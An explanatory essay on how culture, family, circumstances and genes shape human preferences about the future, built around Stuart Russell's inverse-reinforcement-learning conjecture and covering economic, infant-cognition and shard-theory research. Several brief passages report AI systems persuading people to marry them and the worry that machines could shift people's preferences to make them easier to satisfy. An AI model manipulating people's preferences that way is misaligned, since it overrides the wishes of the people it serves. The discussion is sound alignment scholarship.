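# How Social Environment and Culture Form Human Preferences About the Future

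## What is a preference about the future, and what would make it innate or learned?

A preference about the future is a ranking of the ways events could go. One person would rather raise five children on a farm than live alone in a city, while a neighbour has the opposite preference. People also rank futures they will not live to see, such as a world in which their religion survives and one in which it dies out. These rankings differ between neighbours, countries and centuries, and researchers in psychology, economics, sociology and genetics have tried to explain why. Computer scientists joined them more recently, because building a machine that serves human preferences requires knowing what those preferences are about and whether they change.

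The usual question of whether preferences about the future are innate or learned has no answer as it stands, because "preference" and "innate" each have several meanings here.

### Two films of a life

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2019) offers a thought experiment that helps clarify what a preference is. Imagine two films, each showing a life you might lead from now on, in such detail that watching it amounts to living it in compressed form. Afterwards you could say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. Russell, a computer scientist, grants that nobody can carry out this experiment, and a plot summary would often be too little to decide on. He claims that the comparison still has an answer, which depends on who you are now. He likens this to not knowing whether he would enjoy durian, a fruit that some people rank above all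 others for flavour and others compare to sewage. He had never tasted it, but he assumed there was a fact about which group he belonged to.

A preference over futures ranks courses of events, for oneself or for humanity. It ranks them as wholes because a course of events need not be worth the sum of its moments. Russell imagines someone choosing between five periods worth 10 each and five periods of which the middle one is worth 40 and the rest nothing. The first sequence adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but a person who prefers the second is not making a mistake.

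The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference more generally, as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". This excludes several things that everyday speech mixes in with preferences, including predictions and tastes. A woman in a village where everybody has six children may predict that she will have six but wish for two. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates mental states that describe the world, as her prediction does, from those that aim to bring something about in it, and counts preferences among the second kind. The woman's sister may adore babies, but that is a taste, a liking for one thing taken by itself. It does not determine whether she would prefer a life with six children or a life with two children and a medical career.

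Moral values are harder to separate from preferences. A man may think it wrong to have many children on a crowded planet and still long for them, though he means the moral judgment to apply to everyone and the longing is only his own. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a moral conviction can help determine how someone ranks the options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that preferences in economics are "total" evaluations, meaning rankings that already take duty, longing and cost into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects his account and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of this sort. That may well be true for economists, but anyone who asks where a preference comes from probably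 does need one, because the duty and the longing may have different origins.

That leaves the single choice, which is tempting to equate with a preference because choices are what researchers can observe. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and drop the mental state altogether, and much of machine learning still reads preferences off behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the most common formula for doing so:

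P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, and E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. Even with many observed choices, a researcher can't work backwards to U without further assumptions. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot rule out that people act against their own preferences. The same choices could come from a woman who wants many children and acts on it, or from one who wants none and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

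Russell gives a more everyday reason for separating choice from preference. A school-leaver who must choose between "librarian" and "coal miner" does not know how she would react to coal dust or whether the mine will stay open, and she cannot work out how much she would like either career. Her choice is therefore only indirect evidence of how she ranks the two lives. A series of choices can also lead to a future that the chooser ranks below the starting point. In a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person wears a pain device with 1,001 settings. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, and he receives $10,000 each time he does, but he can never turn it back down. Each setting hurts only negligibly more than the last, so each increase seems worth taking. Yet he may end up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money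 to return to zero.

The film test has weaknesses. It assumes that people can rank any two futures or judge them equally good, which logicians call completeness. Plenty of people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and more information might not help them. Memory is another problem. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it added more discomfort to the shorter one. Kahneman's explanation is that they remembered the worst moment and the end and mostly neglected the duration. Someone who had just watched two films of a life might judge them in the same way.

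Russell falls back on the claim that avoiding catastrophe only requires adults to recognise a catastrophic future when somebody describes it clearly. That seems a safe assumption, and it also suggests that people will reject extinction much more firmly than they will rank one tolerable society above another.

### Patience, one's own life and the collective future

Writers use "preferences about the future" to mean any of three things. Economists usually mean time preference, or how much less a reward counts when it comes later. In the simplest model, a benefit worth u today is worth u/(1 + ρ)^t if it arrives in t years, where ρ is the person's annual discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit now. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people care less about future joys and sorrows simply because they lie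 in the future. Stigler and Becker (1977) quote him in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* and disagree. They knew of no significant behaviour that this assumption had helped explain, and they held that stable tastes imply a discount rate of zero.

The discount rate ρ doesn't specify what a person wants to happen. Two people with the same rate can want opposite things: one may want to enter a monastery and the other to found a dynasty. Preferences about one's own life do specify outcomes, such as a career, a marriage or a number of children. So do preferences about the collective future, which concern what kind of society there will be and whether humanity survives. Russell assumes that people's preferences extend to the futures of their grandchildren and of strangers not yet born. His examples of futures to avoid are near-term extinction and the human battery farms of *The Matrix*.

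A single decision can involve all of this. A couple thinking about a fourth child may weigh another sleepless year against company in old age, picture the household they want to live in, and hope that their people will not die out. But the parts can come from different sources, and evidence about patience does little to explain why some people care whether humans exist in a thousand years.

### What "innate" could mean

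The idea that some characteristics come from an organism's nature and others from its environment is ancient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*. Some philosophers would now abandon it. One reason, according to The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, is that genetic causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for innateness, so the obvious reading of "innate" as "caused by genes" fails.

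We can avoid this problem for preferences by asking four narrower questions. Where does the content of the preference come from? Why do people within one society differ in it? Why do societies differ in it? How much can it still change in adulthood? Each question needs a separate answer, even for a single preference such as the wish for a large family.

In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) quotes the psychologists McCauley, Rozin and Schwartz, who say that people are born disliking pain, bitter tastes and many kinds of strong stimulation, and liking sweetness and certain kinds of touch. They write that almost all other adult likes and dislikes "presumably" come from culture. Bowles notes that the literature behind this is about food, so extending it to life plans is an inference. Still, a wish for six children could hardly be innate, since it requires the idea of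 a household and of a number. But an innate drive, meaning a built-in tendency to find something rewarding or aversive, could contribute to that wish. If people enjoy holding an infant without being taught to, part of the wish for children is unlearned, even though the preference for six is learned. Russell takes a broadly similar view, that biology supplies such basics and family and culture supply the rest.

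Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing it with innateness. Dislike of pain is innate, but if everyone in a population disliked it equally, there would be no differences for genes to explain. A learned preference can also be heritable. Suppose every child in a town learns to want a large family by watching admired adults, but children with a placid temperament, which is partly genetic, find a noisy household more attractive. A twin study would then show that the wish is heritable, even though its content is entirely learned.

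### Do societies differ in tastes or in prices?

Genes could help explain why people within each of two countries differ in a preference, yet explain none of the difference between the countries' averages. That difference could arise, for instance, because families live in farmhouses in one country and two-room flats in the other. Lowes notes in a survey for the *Oxford Handbook of Historical Political Economy* that values and beliefs vary between societies. Economists disagree about how much of the difference in behaviour this variation explains.

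Stigler and Becker propose to explain differences in behaviour without assuming differences in taste. They treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who finds people behaving differently should therefore keep looking for a difference in incomes or prices, where "price" includes time and skill. On their account, people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it because practice makes an hour of listening yield more, while their taste stays constant. Similarly, where women can earn good wages, another child costs a mother more in lost pay, so families shrink although nobody's wishes have changed. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they defend it as useful. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that takes its title from their paper, tested whether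 tastes are stable by randomly changing people's opportunities. It found considerable differences between individuals in risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, which counts against the claim that tastes are much the same in everyone, although none of these measures is a preference about the future.

Bowles argues instead that preferences are "endogenous", meaning that markets, firms and other economic institutions help to produce the wants that economists take as their starting point. He compares taking those wants as given to Thomas Hobbes's fiction of men who spring from the earth like mushrooms, already grown. His only evidence on family size is a remark that families shrank and feminist values spread as more women entered paid work, which suggests that economic change alters values. This is only suggestive, since Stigler and Becker could explain the smaller families by the price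 of a mother's time. But Bowles also offers a way to distinguish the two explanations. People keep their preferences when they move, whereas their responses to incentives change with the incentives. If a woman from a country of small families moves to a place where children are cheap to raise and still wants two, prices alone do not explain her choice.

He adds a small model of how a society settles on one preference and not another. Let p be the share of people who wish for a large family. People copy others partly because of how well they do and partly because of how many they are. The two influences balance when

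ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b(small) − b(large)

The right-hand side is the payoff advantage of wanting a small family. On the left, α is the weight of conformity against payoffs, σ is the strength of the majority's pull, and k is the share at which that pull is neutral. Suppose, for illustration, that α and k are one half, σ is 1, and small families have a payoff advantage of 0.3 whatever the neighbours do. The two sides then balance at p = 0.8. If more than 80 percent of people want a large family, conformity outweighs the payoff and the preference spreads to everyone; below 80 percent, it dies out. If two societies with the same genes and prices started at 85 and 75 percent, the first would end up wanting large families and the second small ones.

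Whether real people conform that strongly is an empirical question. Bowles cites cross-cultural work by Robert Edgerton in which people's tribe predicted their value orientations independently of their livelihood and ecology, as we would expect if the model were right.

### What can still change in an adult

Learned preferences can be hard to change. Bowles compares learning preferences to acquiring an accent, which people do without deciding to, and more from friends and rivals than from teachers. An accent is wholly learned, yet most adults would struggle to lose theirs. Inborn dislikes, meanwhile, can fade. Newborns reject bitter tastes, but many of them grow up to drink black coffee.

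Bowles's survey cites a 1965 experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke as evidence that adults' preferences can change. Breer and Locke had subjects work on different sets of tasks, then measured attitudes on matters the tasks had not addressed. They reported that less than four hours of work had changed subjects' views on how to organise a group, as well as more abstract values about the individual and society. But Bowles defines a preference as something that persists over time and across situations, so a change seen within a few hours does not yet qualify.

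Family size shows how hard preference change is to detect. Suppose a couple planned on six children and stopped at two. A census would record two children whatever the reason. Perhaps the rent went up, in which case their preferences are the same and they would have a third child if they had a bigger house. Perhaps they found out, with two toddlers at home, that they had never been people who enjoy a full house. Russell calls this preference update, which means learning more about what one already prefers. It would be preference change if they had moved to a city where all their friends had small families, and the old plan had lost its appeal after some years, although they had learned nothing new about their earlier wish.

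## Where does Stuart Russell think human preferences come from?

Russell cares about the origin of preferences because he wants to build machines that serve them. In a short statement of his proposal, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, prints a reply in which Russell points to his earlier suggestion that a machine could learn billions of separate models, one for each person on Earth, rather than a single official list of values. Changes in people's preferences make this harder. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether the machine should help the person who exists in 2022 or the one who will exist in 2035. He also worries that a machine might gradually shift someone's preferences towards ones that are easier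 to satisfy. To prevent that, its designers would need to know what normally shapes preferences, and Russell's account of this takes up about a page of his book.

### The argument from ancient Rome

On page 240 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers Roman society in the second century, when crowds watched gladiators kill each other, the economy ran on slavery and armies massacred the peoples they defeated. He writes that sensible people today would not want to copy that society's preferences, and that later generations may find our attitudes to the well-being of animals repulsive. He allows that civilisation may simply be drifting rather than progressing.

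If typical preferences change over the centuries, Russell asks, how does each person come to have theirs? Biology accounts for some of them, since people usually avoid pain, hunger and thirst. But human biology has stayed fairly constant, he says, "so the remaining preferences must arise from cultural and family influences."

Russell is arguing by elimination. If human biology has stayed the same since second-century Rome, roughly 75 generations ago if a generation lasts 25 years, it cannot explain why preferences have changed. He gives no evidence that biology stayed the same, though this assumption looks safer when preferences change quickly. For example, new genes would be an implausible explanation for a shift in attitudes between 1990 and 2020.

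Russell thinks the media, government, friends, employers and direct experience continue to shape people's preferences in adulthood. He suggests that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as "genocidal sadists", but cites no study of them. He also writes that companies shape preferences through advertising and even chemical addiction as an accepted way of doing business. People's wishes about end-of-life medical treatment, he notes, often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that nudging somebody hundreds of times a day can move their preferences "a long way".

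### Children as inverse learners

Russell offers a conjecture about how families pass on preferences, which he introduces with the words "quite possibly". He suggests that children constantly run some form of inverse reinforcement learning on their parents and peers to explain what those people do, and then adopt the preferences they have identified.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner receives rewards and punishments and works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Russell proposed the idea for machines in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he explained that a request for coffee reveals only a small part of what a person wants. The person would rather have coffee than not, but does not want their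 bank account emptied to get it. Even a refusal to answer a question is evidence, because it may mean that the question was unwelcome.

For example, suppose a girl is trying to work out whether her father is a saver or a spender, and at first thinks both equally likely. Each time he has spare money, he can save it or spend it. A saver values saving it one unit more than spending it, and a spender values spending it one unit more than saving it, but neither always acts on that preference. With β set to 1 in the choice formula from the previous section, a saver saves each time with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and a spender saves with probability 0.27.

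The girl sees her father save three times in a row. By Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, her new probability that he is a saver is

P(saver | three savings) = 0.5 × 0.73³ / (0.5 × 0.73³ + 0.5 × 0.27³) ≈ 0.95

Her confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.73 after one act, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. If he then spends once, it falls back to 0.88. If all the neighbours are spenders and she starts at 0.10 instead, the same three acts take her to about 0.69.

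So a few observations can teach a child a lot if she is considering the right hypotheses. Suppose we add a third possibility, that her father is a spender who fears losing his job and therefore also saves with probability 0.73. If she starts with equal probabilities for all three, after three acts of saving she gives 49 percent to "saver", 49 percent to "worried spender" and 2 percent to "spender". Three hundred more acts would not help her tell the first two apart, because both predict the same behaviour. She might grow up valuing thrift for its own sake, even though her father would have stopped saving once his job was safe.

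Russell discusses the same difficulty for machines, which need a lot of background knowledge to infer preferences from behavior. In his example, a robot watches a mother, Harriet, slap her ten-year-old daughter Alice in anger and frustration. The robot should usually attribute the slap to a lack of self-control and not conclude that Harriet enjoys hurting children. But when Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, the anger reveals that she wants Alice to have a better chance in life than Harriet had. If children infer preferences in this way, Alice would have to make the same distinctions about her mother, and she would need some understanding of emotions before she could do it well.

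A daughter trying to infer her father's preferences from his actions would need to know what those actions are for. Russell argues that people act within layers of commitments, so that someone typing a word is finishing a sentence, which belongs to a chapter, which serves some longer-term aim. A father might likewise save money for his daughter's education, a pilgrimage or an early retirement. Preferences about the future are at the top of these layers, where they are hardest to infer from any single act. It is therefore much easier to imagine a child copying a parent's habit than accurately working out how that parent ranks whole lives. Conversation presumably helps, since a father can tell his daughter why he saves.

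### From inferring to adopting

The calculation above produces a belief about the father, but it gives the girl no reason to save. She could be 95 percent sure that he is a saver and still intend to spend everything she earns. A boy who understands how much his father wants to drink may become a teetotaller because of it.

One way to see what is missing is to write down the extra step. Let a preference for saving be a number, +1 for a saver and −1 for a spender. The girl's estimate of her father's preference is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Suppose that she starts as a spender herself, at −1, and moves some of the way towards him:

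new preference = (1 − w) × own preference + w × inferred preference

The weight w measures how far she adopts the preference she infers. If w is 0, she stays at −1, however well she understands her father. If w is one half, she ends at −0.05 and hardly cares either way. If w is 1, she ends at 0.90 and is almost as keen a saver as he is. The evidence is the same in all three cases. Inverse reinforcement learning supplies the inferred preference but not the value of w, and Russell doesn't say what determines w.

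Russell wants to build machines in which w is zero, so that the robot has no interests of its own. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), a talk available as a partial transcript, he gives the example of a robot that learns he likes coffee. The robot should make him a cup in the morning but not want to drink the coffee itself. He calls drinking coffee an "indexical" goal, meaning one tied to the individual who has it. Mitigating climate change is a common goal, because everyone is content no matter who achieves it.

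This distinction also matters for children. A daughter who adopts her father's wish to be rich might want him to be rich, or she might want to be rich herself, which could make them rivals. If she adopts his wish that humanity should survive, they both want the same future. Preferences about the collective future may therefore pass between people with less ambiguity than preferences about one's own life, at least once the child has understood them.

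Russell also sees no obvious rational basis for changing one's preferences, as opposed to learning more about them. If Harriet prefers A to B, she has no reason to undergo an experience that will make her prefer B, because she would then choose something she does not now want. Similarly, a girl who already wants to spend has no reason to let herself become a saver. Perhaps this problem doesn't arise for very young children because they have not yet ranked the options. A four-year-old who has never compared a thrifty life with an extravagant one gives nothing up by adopting her father's view. That would explain how people acquire preferences in early childhood better than it would explain how they change them at thirty.

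Social reward could be the missing step. *Value Internalization* (2024) is about learning from such reward, and it starts from the observation that people disagree even about whether curiosity is a virtue to encourage in children or a vice to suppress. A girl whose father smiles whenever she puts a coin in the jar might come to enjoy saving for its own sake and keep doing it when he isn't there. She wouldn't need to infer what he wants. Praise could raise w or replace inference altogether.

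Imitation may also be a source of preferences. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) argued that a system trained to imitate goal-driven humans is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them on its own account. He cited AI systems that try to persuade people to marry them. If he is right, copying behaviour can produce goals without a separate decision to adopt them. He makes this point about language models, not children. If it also applies to children, a child might copy saving first and acquire the preference for it afterwards, which is a different order of events from the one in his book.

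### From "quite possibly" to "likely"

By 2022 Russell had become more confident, though about a more modest claim. In *If We Succeed*, he calls it "likely" that preferences are "at least partially formed by a process resembling inverse reinforcement learning". This claim now covers only part of how preferences form and requires only a resemblance to inverse reinforcement learning. He writes that we "absorb" the preferences that explain the behaviour of people around us. "Absorb" covers both inferring those preferences and adopting them, but doesn't explain how one leads to the other.

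He also gives a new reason for thinking that preferences are plastic, which is that newborns certainly lack the rich, culturally informed preferences of adults. That is true, but it does not by itself show that adults learned them, because some traits appear after birth without being learned. Teeth are one example. Sexual desire arrives years after birth, and much of its timing comes from puberty. The argument is strongest for preferences whose content could not have developed without learning, such as wanting one's country to become a republic.

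Russell thinks that learning preferences by watching others would give cultures some independence from the "otherwise homogenizing effects of our dopamine-based reward system", the brain machinery that makes some experiences rewarding. If people learned only from what felt good to them, their similar brains would lead every society towards similar preferences. A child who learns from watching others can acquire a preference for fasting, which she would not have learned from feeling hungry.

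This helps to explain how a difference between cultures could last, but not where the difference came from or why Roman preferences gave way to ours. In an imaginary town made up entirely of these savers, each child watches one parent make three choices, decides which type the parent is more likely to be, and fully adopts that type. A saver has an 82 percent chance of saving at least twice in three choices, so 18 percent of the children draw the wrong conclusion and become spenders. The share of savers falls to 82 percent in the first generation, 71 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third, and it approaches one half. If the children instead watch thousands of choices, they almost never make a mistake, and the town stays thrifty.

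Neither version of the town changes the way a society does when it abolishes slavery. With few observations its culture becomes an even mixture, and with many it never changes. A lasting movement in one direction requires another force, such as a new religion, a change in wealth or an organised campaign. Russell names one such force when he writes that culture and propaganda mould people's preferences so that they comply with existing power structures. On that view, people with an interest in what parents want may have shaped the preferences that children inherit.

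Russell's more recent work has focused on the consequences of plastic preferences. In the 2024 talk, he called plasticity "one of the major philosophical problems" for his approach, and he was concerned with stopping machines from satisfying people by manipulating them. He did not return to the question of where preferences come from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a paper he co-authored, also assumes that preferences change and examines which of them an AI system should optimise.

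Oliveira and colleagues (2025) reverse the comparison between children and machines. They start from the way children learn the values of the culture they grow up in, and propose that an AI system could likewise acquire a community's values through inverse reinforcement learning. Such a system would be useful if it worked, but it would show only that values can be learned this way, and children might still learn them differently.

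### What constant biology leaves open

Russell's historical argument shows that if human genes have barely changed since the second century, genetic change does not explain why people stopped wanting gladiators. But his conclusion covers all the "remaining preferences", including those that have not changed. A Roman father presumably wanted his children to outlive him, as most fathers do now. That wish is one of the remaining preferences, since it isn't a case of avoiding pain, hunger or thirst. Yet an argument from change gives no reason to attribute it to culture.

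Biology may have contributed even to preferences that did change. Suppose that people's appetite for violent entertainment is the product of an innate excitement at watching fights, b, and their culture's encouragement of it, c. Suppose also that b is 2 in both periods, while c falls from 3 in Rome to 1 today. The appetite, b × c, then falls from 6 to 2, entirely because of culture. But if b had been 0, the appetite would have been 0 in both periods, however much the culture encouraged it. When the two factors multiply like this, it makes no sense to ask what share of the Roman preference was cultural.

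The argument also does not explain differences between individuals, because comparing the averages of two periods, like comparing those of two countries, cannot show why neighbours differ. Russell's durian example allows for genetic differences. He says he could learn whether he would like the fruit by comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters, and he imagines a robot detecting that Harriet has "a strong genetic predisposition" to despise its flavour. Liking a fruit is different from ranking futures, but genes could influence such a ranking through temperament, as in the earlier example of placid children who find a noisy household attractive.

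"Biology" includes more than genes. Better food and fewer infections can change people's bodies within a generation without changing their DNA. A population that expects to live to 80 may well plan differently from one in which many people die at 40, and part of that difference is biological.

Russell's largest omission is circumstances. His "must" allows only culture and biology, which leaves no room for wealth, technology or safety except where they work through culture. Yet they could act in at least two other ways. They could change what people do without changing their preferences, which is the explanation Stigler and Becker would try first. A landowner who gives up slaves because machines have become cheaper has not necessarily come to prefer a world without slavery. Circumstances could also change preferences directly. Someone who went hungry as a child may want security above everything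 else for the rest of her life, even if her parents admired risk and nobody around her praised caution. Russell accepts a source of this kind, which is not culture or family in any ordinary sense, when he includes "our own direct experiences" in his list for adults, and the patients he mentions whose wishes change after they fall ill seem to be examples of it.

Russell could reply with an argument from *Value Internalization*, which holds that differences in the physical environment are unlikely to be enough to explain how much people vary. Most environments do not determine what people should aim at, and beyond basic needs such as survival, people often decide collectively how important a goal is. People with a full granary, for example, could build a temple, feed the poor or raise an army. This seems right, and it makes it hard to believe that wealth alone could have replaced Roman preferences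 with modern ones. But the argument rests on plausibility and does not show how much the physical and social environments each matter. Measuring that would require people whose wealth changed while the views of their parents and neighbours did not. Comparing Rome with the present cannot separate the two influences, because nearly everything except genes changed together.

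## What could evolution have built into human preferences?

Most fathers today presumably share the Roman father's hope that his children would outlive him. Perhaps each generation taught that hope to the next. Or evolution may have built into people either the hope itself or just a pleasure in their children that leads most parents to it. Evolution could also have given people a talent for coming to want whatever their neighbours want, which would leave the content of their preferences to culture.

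### The case for innate content

Natural selection gives us good reason to expect some innate preferences, since parents who cared whether their young survived would have left more descendants than parents who did not. Simple animals find food, avoid danger and reproduce without any idea of the future, so genes shaped goal-directed behaviour long before any brain could plan. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, recounts Darwin's view that the human moral sense arose from parental and social instincts that evolved in mammals, and adds that recent research supports it. She also thinks that changes in child-rearing may be altering the moral sense, so on her account these instincts still need a suitable upbringing.

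Human universals strengthen the case. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued against the idea that the mind starts out empty and culture fills it, and reprinted the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits reported in every known society. Even the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a critic of innate content, grants in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) that all human cultures seem to have norms of some kind, and that most societies forbid killing and assault and encourage sharing and helping. But societies differ widely in how much violence they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders, and in their views of who should help whom.

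But a preference can be universal without being innate. Heyes points out that societies may arrive at roughly the same solutions because they face similar problems of cooperation and their members have the same general mental abilities. A society that let its members kill each other freely, for example, would probably not have survived to be studied.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Finding a preference in children who have had no chance to learn it would be more convincing evidence that it is innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument about language, reasoning that if children know more than their surroundings could have taught them, some of that knowledge must be innate. Heyes thinks the test is sound and that researchers should apply it to norms.

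Studies of babies come closest to doing so. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes an experiment that Hamlin published with Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom in 2007. Infants of six and ten months repeatedly watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character bumped the climber up the hill and another bumped it down. An experimenter then let the infants reach for one of the two characters, and both age groups tended to choose the helper.

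Other researchers suspected a simpler cause. The climber bounced in some scenes, and infants might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin tested this by setting the bouncing against a social cue, and reported that infants' preferences depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal.

*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes a second experiment, in which one puppet tried to open a box with a toy inside while another helped and a third got in the way. In the original study, 75 percent of nine-month-olds reached for the helper. Salvadori and her colleagues tried twice to replicate this result, once with the original method and once with small changes, and failed both times.

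*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a later attempt at the hill experiment, made with detailed advice from Hamlin. The researchers showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and exactly 16 reached for the helper. If three-quarters of all infants preferred helpers, 16 or fewer in a sample of 32 would choose the helper only about 0.2 percent of the time. If 60 percent did, this would happen about 16 percent of the time. The result therefore makes a strong preference unlikely, at least with these videos, but doesn't rule out a weak one.

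ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale because it was the most widely cited demonstration of its kind. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) reported evidence that infants do not prefer helpers in this set-up. It concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later or does not exist.

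However, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers, using a scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box. Still, these experiments are no longer strong evidence that morality is innate. Even a reliable result would leave room for learning, since a six-month-old has already had hundreds of feeds and cuddles and may have learned that helpful people are good to be near. Heyes cites brain recordings and computer models that fit this kind of explanation. Wanting to hold the puppet that helped is also very different from wanting to live in a society where people help each other.

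### Can genes attach a preference to an idea?

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against detailed innate preferences. His example was an engineer who wants a machine to value trees. The machine will learn its own concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training where in its network that concept will form. The engineer therefore can't write a program in advance to find the concept and attach a value to it. Turner thinks that, for the same reason, genes can't directly attach a value to a concept that a brain learns.

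To make people fear death as such, genes would need to build a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. A newborn has no concept of death to connect to such a circuit. She acquires one over several years, from dead birds, funerals and what adults tell her. Turner thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably begins with random connections, so the concept will form in different places in different people. Even the location of the broad region that processes language varies from person to person. Her genes, which were fixed at conception, therefore cannot specify where her concept of death will form.

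The senses don't present this difficulty. Nerve cells from the eye start in a predictable place, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. Turner concludes that genes specify relatively simple things, including the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some rewards. He doubts that genes can directly detect thoughts about one's family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or another person's status. Preferences about the future involve ideas at least as abstract, such as the prosperity of one's grandchildren or the extinction of humanity, which no sense organ can detect.

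If Turner is right, something else must explain why most people care about their families. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, according to which values grow out of simple rewards. When an action leads to a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the action. Over many years a person acquires many learned tendencies, or "shards", each of which becomes active in situations like those that formed it. For example, a toddler who finds warmth and food near her mother learns to seek her mother out, and this could later grow into concern for her mother's future. According to the theory, genes can influence values only indirectly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has used twin studies to argue that the theory underrates the influence of genes.

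Several critics replied that genes could encode a way to identify a concept without specifying where in the brain it will form. They pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother. The chick starts with a crude built-in detector for large things that move nearby. Normally that thing is its mother, and the chick soon learns to tell her apart from everything else, but a chick that first sees a human may follow the human instead. Genes might similarly encode a few rough cues for death: it follows severe illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it leaves a creature unable to do anything. The brain could then attach fear to whichever learned concept best fits those cues.

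Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it doesn't require access to an abstract concept. The proposed cues for death are partly abstract, and genes would first have to encode a way to detect them. Defenders of his argument added that children often need to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. They also think people could come to fear death without any special circuit, since a mother who wants to see her daughter grow up, for example, already has a reason not to die.

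Another objection is that ordinary learning could connect ideas to older circuits that regulate hunger and fear, so genes wouldn't need to specify where in the brain each idea is. Animals had these circuits before they had a cortex, and the cortex may learn partly by predicting what the circuits will do. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but he asked for evidence that it applies to abstract concepts.

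Turner also considered people blind from birth. In their brains, the areas that normally process vision do other work, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere unusual. Yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. This is good evidence against a circuit that relies on the concept being in a fixed place, but a circuit that identified it by rough cues might still work.

Turner put the chance that genes pick out several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to a colleague, then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of a dispute from the 1950s. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that calling the pecking innate did nothing to explain how it developed. Turner's percentages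 are personal judgments, and nobody has made measurements that would settle them. One critic suggested looking for a genetic difference that visibly changes only how people think about power. Finding one would show that genes can have precise effects on such ideas, by whatever route, though it would be hard to prove that the difference had no other effects.

The argument makes it implausible that genes contain a ready-made wish for grandchildren or for the survival of one's nation. It is a much weaker case against innate cues that make some wishes easy to learn. Turner accepts that such cues exist, and he and the critics disagree mostly about how far the cues' influence extends.

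### A drive that takes its content from other people

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out how such cues could produce social preferences. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out random and builds up a person's understanding of the world. The "steering subsystem", which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. It rewards things like eating when hungry and penalizes pain. As the learning subsystem develops concepts, the person comes to want the things it associates with reward.

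Byrnes therefore also faces Turner's problem of explaining how the thought of an insult can trigger an innate reaction if the brain has to learn what an insult is. He suggests that crude detectors trigger the reaction at first. An evolutionarily old visual area in the midbrain responds to simple patterns, the brainstem directs attention to them, and the amygdala learns which thoughts go with the reaction that follows. After enough experience, the thought can trigger the reaction by itself.

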